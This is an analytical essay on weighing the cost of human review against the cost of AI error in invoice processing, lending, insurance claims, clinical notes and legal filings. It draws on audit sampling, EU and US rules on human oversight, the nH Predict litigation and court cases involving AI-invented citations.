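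A system can avoid relying on old data by auditing a fresh random sample. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) proves this for software that decides which possible power-grid failures engineers need to examine in detail. In each period, the system draws a random sample of the current cases, checks the sample fully and resets its threshold. The guarantee holds for that period however much conditions have changed, because the sample comes from the same cases that the threshold will sort. An invoice system could do the same each month if it held payments until the audit was complete. If it audits invoices it has already paid, the guarantee covers only that month, and using the new threshold the next month assumes that little has changed.

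Audits don't have to be large, but very small ones are easy to misread. In the table at the start of this section, a threshold of 0.90 accepts 8,000 fields, 1% of them wrong. A random 2% audit would check 160 of these fields and find no errors about one month in five. If a new layout raised the error rate to 5%, the same audit would find about eight errors, and the company would notice. At 17 cents a field, the audit costs about $27 a month, although opening 160 separate invoices to check one field on each would cost more. Checking every field on 14 invoices would be quicker but would give weaker evidence, because errors tend to cluster on the same invoices.

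A purely random sample will contain few of the rare items in which errors are expensive, such as changes of bank details. Lonkar suggests sampling these more heavily and correcting for it when estimating the overall error rate. Auditors miss errors too, so they should read the value from the page before they see what the software extracted.

Automatic monitoring can't replace this work. A sudden rise in blurry scans or unfamiliar layouts is a good reason to check more documents, but Lonkar notes that such signals can't show how accurate the software is without labelled examples. Audits provide those labels. Jin and colleagues plan to update the score and the threshold using the sample checks banks must already carry out, including checks on automatically approved items.

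Recent audits are more relevant than old ones, so a company may want to give them more weight. The tutorial on conformal prediction describes ways to do this and explains that discounting older data leaves a smaller effective sample and a less certain threshold. Brom and Weigang found that when changing conditions made a model less accurate, rechecking the threshold in every period met the promised accuracy most often.

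The right response to a bad audit depends on where the errors are. If they are spread across many suppliers, the company should raise the threshold and accept lower coverage. If all eight come from one supplier's new layout, a higher threshold would send clerks thousands of correct fields and might still let that supplier's invoices through, because the software misreads them with high confidence. Temporarily sending every invoice from that supplier to a person would cost less and work better.

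## How banks, insurers and accountants weigh review against error

Banks usually consider accepting a wrong value much worse than reviewing a correct one. Jin and colleagues, who work at the bank OCBC, call the first a financial or compliance error and the second "only a small efficiency cost". This is the asymmetry argument, but for some errors the loss *L* doesn't shrink with the amount. For example, a €40 payment to someone on a sanctions list breaks the law just as a €40,000 payment does.

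The cost of review is small only for a single item. Jin and colleagues also write that checking extracted fields by hand still makes up most of the cost of processing a document at most financial institutions. Even with their scoring method, a person would have to check most fields on real invoices to meet a 5% error target.

### The second signature

Financial firms required review long before they used AI. Under dual approval, also called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, one employee prepares a payment and another has to release it. The second person can catch typing errors and also makes theft harder. An employee who can add a supplier, enter an invoice and release the payment can invent a supplier and pay herself, but she needs an accomplice if different people do these jobs.

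An AI agent can remove this protection without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent takes over preparing payments and the company keeps its one approver. A dishonest approver used to need a colleague to enter a false invoice, but now she only has to email one to the agent's mailbox. The company can restore the protection by preventing her from adding suppliers or changing their bank details. The review rule doesn't cover this risk because it compares only the unintentional errors of the software and the reviewer.

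US law has never required a second person to review every payment. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires listed companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation can be a standing rule, such as paying any invoice under $1,000 that matches its purchase order. The act defines reasonable assurance as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs, which allows companies to weigh the cost of a control against the loss it prevents.

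Requiring extra approvals also helps less than one might expect. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. One person entered the payment and two approved it. According to a federal court's 2021 findings, all three believed that ticking one box in the payment software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, when they needed to tick three. A pop-up warned that money was about to leave the bank but didn't show the amount.

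If two approvers each caught 70% of errors independently, only 9% would get past both. At Citibank, the approvers shared a misunderstanding, so the second added almost no protection. The lenders initially kept about $500 million, and Citibank won the right to recover it only on appeal two years later.

### What EU law requires of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, these include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The annex exempts software that detects financial fraud.

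These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the responsible authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

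Article 14 of the act deals with human oversight. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

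Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the act's duty to monitor the system, but it must still choose reviewers who meet the Article 26 requirements.

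A clerk who signs off credit scores but has no power to change a decision would therefore not be enough. But neither article requires anyone to measure the catch rate or sets a minimum for it. A lender might still comply even if a trained reviewer with full authority missed two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to check every output, since oversight only has to be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, not for loans.

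A review step can affect whether a system counts as high-risk. On its *Essential Services* page, the European Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health-care benefits, because the software performs a narrow task and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If officials in practice read only the summary, the reason for the exemption disappears. A tool that summarises payslips for a loan officer might qualify on the same grounds, but a bank that uses one agent for everything is less likely to qualify. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk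 Classification 2026* (2026).

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

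In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for lenders to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee signs every refusal. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to turn to, because the bank usually can't explain the score and the agency would deny having decided anything.

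The ruling depends on what lenders do in practice. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with a low score, although an employee could in theory have decided differently.

Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines go further than Article 14 in one respect, because they cover what the reviewer does with the case as well as what she is able to do. A lender whose staff depart from the score in one case out of 5,000 would have trouble showing that the staff decide anything. They might rarely depart from it because the score is very good, but the lender would need evidence of that beyond its approval log.

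### US guidance on models and agents

From 2011, US supervisors judged banks' models by a guidance text known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The revised guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. This applies to the experts who examine the model, not to a clerk who checks its outputs one by one, but the same tests work well for a clerk. For example, a clerk whose manager rewards her for clearing 200 files a day isn't very independent.

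Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly, so the guidance covers a conventional statistical credit score but not a language model that reads the loan file.

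An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complains that bankers have to sort out many concerns about agents themselves. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expects other risk-management practices to support the adoption of these systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the guidance, said the supervisors planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

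Despite the exclusion of agents, federal examiners already question banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches during routine examinations, Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

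The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for the agency's examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and that the software's technical sophistication matters less. The OCC notes, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

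According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a person on the loop needs both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". Someone watching 10,000 payments an hour may have the authority but not the ability. The bank can choose the level of human involvement based on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume, among other factors. These factors are similar to the terms of the review rule, since consequences and reversibility determine *L*, and volume determines how many reviewers the bank needs. But the framework is not binding, and it leaves banks to put numbers on these factors.

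### The loan file

Suppose an AI system reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements, and a model uses the results to recommend whether to approve a mortgage. If the system records a monthly salary of €2,400 as €4,200, the bank may grant a loan that the applicant can't repay. The bank bears most of that loss, though the borrower also ends up in debt, and the error is hard to undo once the bank has paid out the money. If the system understates the salary instead, the bank may refuse an applicant who could have repaid. The bank then loses only its profit on one loan, while the applicant may lose a home to another buyer.

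The lender's own costs therefore favour reviewing approvals. Suppose a wrongly granted loan costs the lender €6,000 on average and a wrongly refused one costs it €600. Suppose also that a loan officer's check costs €30, catches 70% of errors and introduces none. Checking approvals then saves money if more than about 0.7% of them are wrong, while checking refusals saves money only if more than about 7% are wrong.

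If the wrong refusal also costs the applicant €2,400, the total loss is €3,000 and the second threshold falls to 1.4%. A lender has little financial reason to include the applicant's loss. Article 22 partly makes up for that by giving rights to applicants, who are far more likely to contest a refusal than an approval.

A sensible lender would therefore have two review steps. An officer would check income and existing debts against the documents before the bank approves a large or borderline loan. Another person with authority to change the result would review refusals, either before the bank sends them or when an applicant objects. Waiting for an objection is cheaper, but it misses applicants who don't realise that the software misread their salary. Telling applicants which figures the decision relied on would help them spot such errors.

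Different rules apply to different parts of the file. The Commission does not consider software high-risk if it only values the house offered as security, and Annex III covers credit scores for people, not companies. A wrong valuation can still cost a bank more than a wrong salary, so these legal categories are a poor guide to where a bank's own money is at risk.

### The insurance claim

An insurer can pay too much on a claim or too little. If it pays a claim it doesn't owe, it bears the loss and will rarely get the money back from a customer who has spent it. Wrongly refusing a claim shifts the loss to the customer, who may have gone months without a car or paid for treatment with borrowed money by the time the insurer reverses the refusal on appeal.

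Paying small claims without review often makes sense. Suppose the average claim is €300, a review costs €15 and 3% of payments are wrong. Accepting the errors costs €9 per claim on average, which is less than the cost of a review, even one that catches every error.

The same calculation gives a badly wrong answer for refusals if the insurer counts only its own money. Wrongly refusing a €300 claim leaves the insurer €300 better off unless the customer complains, so reviewing refusals appears to have no benefit. The insurer has to either count the customer's loss or always have a person confirm refusals. The system can then approve many small claims without review, while a person handles the rest. MSIG's published figure fits this pattern, since it covers claims that the system approves and pays.

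*Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, an October Newsweek newsletter (Mills, 2026), describes a similar arrangement. The example comes from Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of Taktile, which sells software for automating financial decisions. An agent extracts information from the documents and compares it with the customer's cover. The insurer's existing rules then decide routine claims, and unusual ones go to a person. This split makes review easier because a reviewer can tell whether the agent misread a document or a rule produced a bad result.

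A private health insurer may have no duty under Article 14 of the EU AI Act to have a person oversee its claims software, because the Commission places claims management for health insurance outside the high-risk category. The Commission reasons that such software checks whether a claim is valid and how much to pay, and doesn't assess risk or set a price. It accepts that the outcome may affect how much people benefit from their insurance. It treats software that flags suspicious applications for public sickness benefits as high-risk, even though an official takes over every flagged case. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a private insurer if its software refuses a claim by itself and the effect on the claimant is serious enough.

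### The supplier payment

In accounts payable, the most expensive error is usually sending a large sum to the wrong bank account. The company bears the loss unless it can recover the money. A regular supplier will normally return a duplicate payment or deduct it from the next invoice, but a criminal who submitted false bank details will have moved the money within hours. Misreading the description of the goods, by contrast, costs little and is easy to correct.

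The review step therefore belongs just before payment, with a separate check on changed bank details. For that check, the clerk has to call the supplier on a phone number the company already had, because a forged invoice will show the forged account number.

Delays also matter less for payments than for loans and claims. An invoice due in 30 days can usually wait until tomorrow without anyone noticing, so a clerk can check a whole day's payments together. A borrower or claimant is waiting for an answer, so each hour in the queue matters. A company therefore has good reason to keep more review in its payment process than an insurer keeps for small claims, even if the software is equally accurate in both.

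Article 14 and Article 22 rarely apply to supplier payments, because the supplier is normally a company and nobody is judging its creditworthiness. The paying company checks because faulty payments lose it money and because its accountants and auditors need evidence that its controls worked. Most finance chiefs in Maximor's survey considered human oversight critical, but an approval log doesn't show whether the approver examined a payment. Auditors need other evidence, such as the number of faulty payments the approver has stopped.

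### The argument for less review

The OCC recognizes that human review has drawbacks. It says AI can help banks serve customers faster and more consistently and can free skilled staff for more valuable work. It doesn't measure how long customers now wait for a reviewer, so a bank would have to time its own queue. Automation almost certainly shortens the wait, though, because a claim that software pays immediately doesn't have to wait behind others.

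There is better evidence that people are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company. Working independently, underwriters set premiums for the same cases and claims adjusters estimated the cost of the same claims. Two underwriters' premiums typically differed by 55% of their average, and two adjusters' estimates by 43%. Most executives had expected about 10%. If one adjuster put a claim at €8,000, another might well have put it at €12,400.

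These results weaken the case for sending judgements to whichever reviewer is free. They matter much less for extracted values, because two clerks will almost always read the same total on a clear invoice. Software can also be consistently wrong, and an insurer whose software undervalues every claim for water damage has a larger problem than one whose adjusters sometimes value claims too high and sometimes too low.

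Fixed rules can be better than reviewers when a question has a definite answer. Wehmeyer gives the example of a policy against approving businesses in a certain country. A rule applies that policy to every case and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Bank leaders already worry that reviewers will overlook the mistakes of a model that is usually right. The Citibank payment is an even clearer example. Two approvers let it through, but software that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have stopped it immediately.

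Wehmeyer also recommends testing an agent on past cases with known outcomes before it goes into use. This can reveal errors that a reviewer would miss, because the person running the test already has the answer. But lenders can't tell whether the people they refused would have repaid, so the test is much better at finding bad approvals than bad refusals. In insurance claims, the recorded outcome may be an adjuster's mistake.

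Taktile sells software that combines agents, rules and human review, so Wehmeyer has an interest in recommending all three, but some of his advice makes automation look less impressive. He warns that a company can raise its automation rate "while damaging business performance" if the system starts to approve bad loans or pay invalid claims. He suggests tracking approval and refusal rates over time, along with how often reviewers correct the agent. He also wants reviewers to see what information the agent used and how it reached its conclusion, so that they don't approve its work without checking it. OCBC's system similarly gives the reasons for each field's score, such as an unfamiliar layout or a disagreement between two models, so reviewers can look in the right place first.

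According to Mills, banks and insurers often start by having an AI agent handle a narrow group of simple cases, then add more as it proves accurate. This is cheaper than reviewing everything indefinitely, and it limits the damage if the agent turns out to be unreliable. But accuracy on claims for cracked phone screens is weak evidence of accuracy on claims for house fires, so people should check each new kind of claim closely at first.

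## How health care and legal practice weigh review against error

In health care and law, a named professional signs the medical note or court filing and answers for it personally, including to a regulator who can take away the licence to practise. When a clerk wrongly confirms an invoice, by contrast, her employer usually bears the loss. For doctors and lawyers, review is therefore a personal duty as well as an expense. A clinic may calculate that a second look at a routine note isn't worth a doctor's time, but that calculation will do little to protect the doctor who signed the note if it is wrong.

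### Signing an AI-drafted note

Federal rules require US hospitals that take Medicare patients to have the person responsible for a service authenticate its entry in the medical record, even if an AI scribe drafted it. The draft becomes part of the record when the clinician signs it, no matter how carefully she has read it. Her signature can make an error harder to catch later, because the next clinician sees a colleague's signed note rather than an AI draft.

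Even a poor review of these drafts can be worth its cost, because errors are common. Suppose a clinician's time costs $150 an hour and she reads each draft for two minutes, so each review costs $5. If 31% of drafts contain an important error, as in Fox and colleagues' test of three scribes, and she catches a third of these errors, each one caught costs about $48. A missing allergy could easily cost more than that. If reading for six minutes let her catch two-thirds, each additional error caught would cost about $97, which still seems cheap.

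Time is the harder constraint, because a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would spend two hours on the longer check instead of 40 minutes. The extra 80 minutes would be enough for four more appointments, so the clinician would delay care for some patients to protect others from errors in their notes.

### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use software to help decide whether care is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

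The law allows software to approve care and requires a human reviewer only for refusals, which an insurer has little financial reason to review. It specifies what the reviewer must consider but, like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, sets no minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch.

Limiting the requirement to refusals also avoids a lot of waiting. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, and its software would approve 900 and refuse 100. At ten minutes each, physicians would need 167 hours to review all of them but only 17 to review the refusals. Full review would stop some unnecessary treatment, but 900 more patients would have to wait for a physician, and nearly all of them would still be approved. When SB 1120 took effect, California gave insurers up to five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. A patient's condition can get worse in that time,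 so requiring a physician's decision works well only if the insurer employs enough physicians.

SB 1120 probably doesn't bind Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, because federal law overrides most state rules for these plans. A federal rule requires a physician or another appropriate professional to review the decision when these plans deny care as medically unnecessary.

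### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over AI and denied care concerns Medicare Advantage and nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians to decide when to stop paying for care.

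The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

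No court has decided whether the central allegations are true:

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth's answer | What the court has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nH Predict decide coverage? | Yes, in place of physicians | No, it is a guide, and medical directors decide | Left the question for later |
| Did staff have to follow it? | Yes, under threat of dismissal | Denied | Ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on staff incentives |
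| Were most denials wrong? | More than 90% were reversed on appeal | Denied | Made no finding |
| Did the company obstruct appeals? | Yes, by issuing a new denial after each successful appeal | Denied | Assumed it was true, only to decide whether the case could continue |

In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the two surviving claims concern the insurance contract, which stated that clinical staff and physicians make the coverage decisions. These claims depend on whether they did make the decisions, not on how often the tool was wrong.

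A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, told Becker's that the tool helps staff tell providers and families what care a patient may need, and is not used to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth also says medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). But a medical director's signature wouldn't show how much the tool influenced the decision. Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection. If staff risked discipline for missing that target, as he writes, they had a strong reason not to disagree with the tool.

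The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works, whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it, but not the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which the magistrate judge wrote had confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase doesn't show that the tool caused the denials or that they were wrong, since the company could have been approving too much care before.

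The case is still far from trial. In May 2026, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may have changed, because in September she let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and pointed out that the court has not certified a class.

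### What a reversed denial can show

The 90% error rate that many posts and articles attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, according to Potter. In the complaint, 90% is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. The other 998 denials were not reviewed again, so their error rate could be anywhere from near zero to near 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate likely overstates the error rate.

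Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers give a firmer lower limit. According to Potter, these insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. That makes about 307,000 reversals, or nearly 10% of all denials. Some reversals may have been due to new evidence rather than a mistake in the original decision, and the figures cover decisions made with and without AI. An insurer could learn much more by having independent physicians examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

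A wrong denial does most harm while the patient waits for someone to correct it. The Minnesota judge noted that people whose coverage ends during treatment often have to pay for it themselves or go without, and that later payment can't undo the resulting injuries. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which benefits continued during the appeal and the court found no irreparable harm. If an insurer keeps paying until a physician has reviewed the case, the patient still gets care during a slow review, and the insurer has a reason to hire more reviewers because delays cost it money.

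### The duty to check a court filing

Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in 2024, applies existing professional rules to generative AI. It advises lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limits and to check its output. How much they should check depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

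This is close to the review rule, because it lets a lower error rate justify less checking. But a short clean record proves little, since 20 AI-drafted summaries without an error don't rule out an error rate of one in ten. Williams (2026) adds in *From Process to Evidence* that results on one task are a poor guide to results on another. A tool that summarises short documents well may draft arguments badly. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that lawyers have a duty to judge these tools but almost no evidence to judge them with.

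Opinion 512 is advice, but some courts have written verification into their own rules. Since June 2026, New York has had a model rule, which judges may adopt, requiring anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

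The leading English judgment is *Ayinde*, which the High Court issued in June 2025 on two matters together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that this duty also covers research they receive from someone else. It told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not been enough.

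### How many invented citations courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of court decisions worldwide in cases where AI produced invented material, usually fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes his work. His database held 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *ai hallucination cases a compiled list artificial intelligence trends* (2025), and 1,455 by May 2026. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 in November 2026, and Williams gives 2,293.

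The barrister Matthew Lee's list of UK cases involving AI hallucinations and fake citations reached 100 in October 2026, including suspected as well as confirmed cases (Lee, 2026). Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

It is sometimes impossible to tell where a fake citation came from. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI for that section, and the court did not determine the source. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a separate tracker still listed the case as an AI incident. The source made no difference for the lawyer, because the duty to verify applies with or without AI.

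These counts are not error rates, because they omit fake citations that nobody noticed and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. AI use has grown. Williams cites a study of 1,600 US federal civil complaints in which the share flagged as containing AI-written text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes. The number of cases could therefore rise even if AI-assisted filings have become more reliable.

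Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer, according to Hicks, but professionals make the same mistake. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited a made-up case to the English High Court and that two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search.

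### Three minutes against a sanction

The penalties vary widely. The Nebraska court removed the false citations and the arguments that relied on them, then referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. A US judge fined another lawyer $2,500 personally, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. A California lawyer lost the right to represent his clients in a Massachusetts case and had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay $31,100 between them. In *Ayinde*, the court referred the lawyers to their regulators, but its judgment lists harsher possible penalties, including contempt proceedings and, for deliberately misleading a court, prosecution for an offence that carries up to life imprisonment.

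Confirming that a cited case exists might take three minutes, which costs $15 at $300 an hour. Even the $2,500 fine is 167 times as much. But this is the asymmetry argument again, and it leaves out how often a brief would lead to a fine. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. Confirming that they all exist takes an hour and costs $300, and reading the relevant passages takes another four hours and costs $1,200. If the lawyer counts only the penalty, each check pays for itself when it would prevent that penalty in at least this share of briefs:

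| Penalty | Confirming that the cases exist ($300) | Reading them ($1,200) |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 12% | 48% |
| $10,000 | 3% | 12% |
| $31,100 | 1% | 4% |

If the software rarely invents cases, a fine is therefore a fairly weak reason to check its work. Most of the loss comes from the chance that the client loses an argument or the whole case, or that the lawyer loses the client or the right to practise. If these outcomes raise the average loss to $200,000, the thresholds fall to 0.15% and 0.6%, and both checks are easy to justify for any tool that makes such errors even occasionally.

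The table also suggests that errors about what real cases say will remain. Confirming that a case exists is easy and getting easier, because organisations such as the Free Law Project, where Hicks's article appeared, build free tools that compare citations with court records. These tools can't check whether a real case supports the argument. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type up to December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. The lawyer in Brinsa's example had cited real cases with invented quotations. When he learned of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

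### Sampling the discarded documents

Litigation also includes a kind of review in which lawyers have measured human and machine errors for years. Before a trial, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. A large company may need to search hundreds of thousands of emails, which reviewers or software sort into relevant and irrelevant.

Recall and precision describe the result of the search. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection of 100,000 are relevant. If the software selects 12,000 documents and 8,000 of them are relevant, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%.

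In a real case, nobody knows in advance how many documents are relevant. The legal team can estimate the number by reading a random sample of the 88,000 documents that the software discarded. If lawyers read 1,500 and find 34 relevant ones, or 2.3%, this suggests that the software missed about 2,000. Allowing for sampling error, recall is probably between 74% and 85%. At 50 documents an hour, reading the sample takes 30 hours, while reading all the discarded documents would take 1,760 hours.

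The share of relevant documents in the discard pile can be misleading by itself. If 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant and the software finds half of them, only about 0.5% of the discarded documents are relevant, but recall is just 50%.

Measurements of this kind have often been unflattering to people. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when the searches had found about 20%. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared people who read every document with software that learned from a smaller number of human decisions:

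| Method | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| People reading every document | 59% | 32% |
| Software with human review of about 2% of documents | 77% | 85% |

The comparison somewhat favoured the software, because Grossman and Cormack chose two of the most successful teams from a research competition, one of them Cormack's own. But it seriously challenged the assumption that having a person read everything is the safest method. US courts have approved such software since 2012, and English courts since 2016.

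A generative model can do the same sorting. It reads each document along with a description of what is relevant, then marks the document relevant or not. The sampling test still works because it examines the discarded documents, regardless of what discarded them. As with confidence thresholds, the team should draw its final sample only after it has finished adjusting the model's instructions.

US federal rules limit discovery to what is proportionate, so a search doesn't have to find every relevant document. One factor is whether "the burden or expense of the proposed discovery outweighs its likely benefit". The magistrate judge in the nH Predict case applied this rule when she ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some documents but not others.

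### Why the test doesn't work for a brief

Sampling works for document review because the collection is fixed. Every document the software missed is still in the discard pile, where a lawyer can find it. Williams argues that a drafted text has no such pile. If an AI-written brief omits a decision that binds the court, the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. Nobody can say that a brief contains 80% of the relevant law either, because there is no agreed list of what it should contain.

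Williams concludes that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document. This seems right for a single brief but too strong when applied to the tool that wrote it. A firm could have the tool draft 200 briefs on questions its lawyers have already researched, then count how many omit an authority the lawyers consider essential. Williams himself calls for shared tests that measure error rates by task. A firm could use such a rate to help decide how much checking its lawyers should do, but a lawyer couldn't use it to determine whether a particular brief contains an error.

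Published error rates for legal AI are of limited use here. Williams cites studies in which general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of case law questions incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. These studies tested models that are now several generations old, and they evaluated answers to questions rather than whole filings. Williams notes that they didn't measure how serious the errors were or how easily a lawyer would notice them.

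### Does a signature reduce errors?

A sceptic could say that requiring a signature only decides whom to blame. Williams argues similarly that a lawyer who certifies a filing takes responsibility for it but does not show that her review worked. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented citations even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The lawyer in Brinsa's example chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In *Lacey*, one firm passed AI-assisted research to another, and apparently nobody at either firm checked it before filing the brief.

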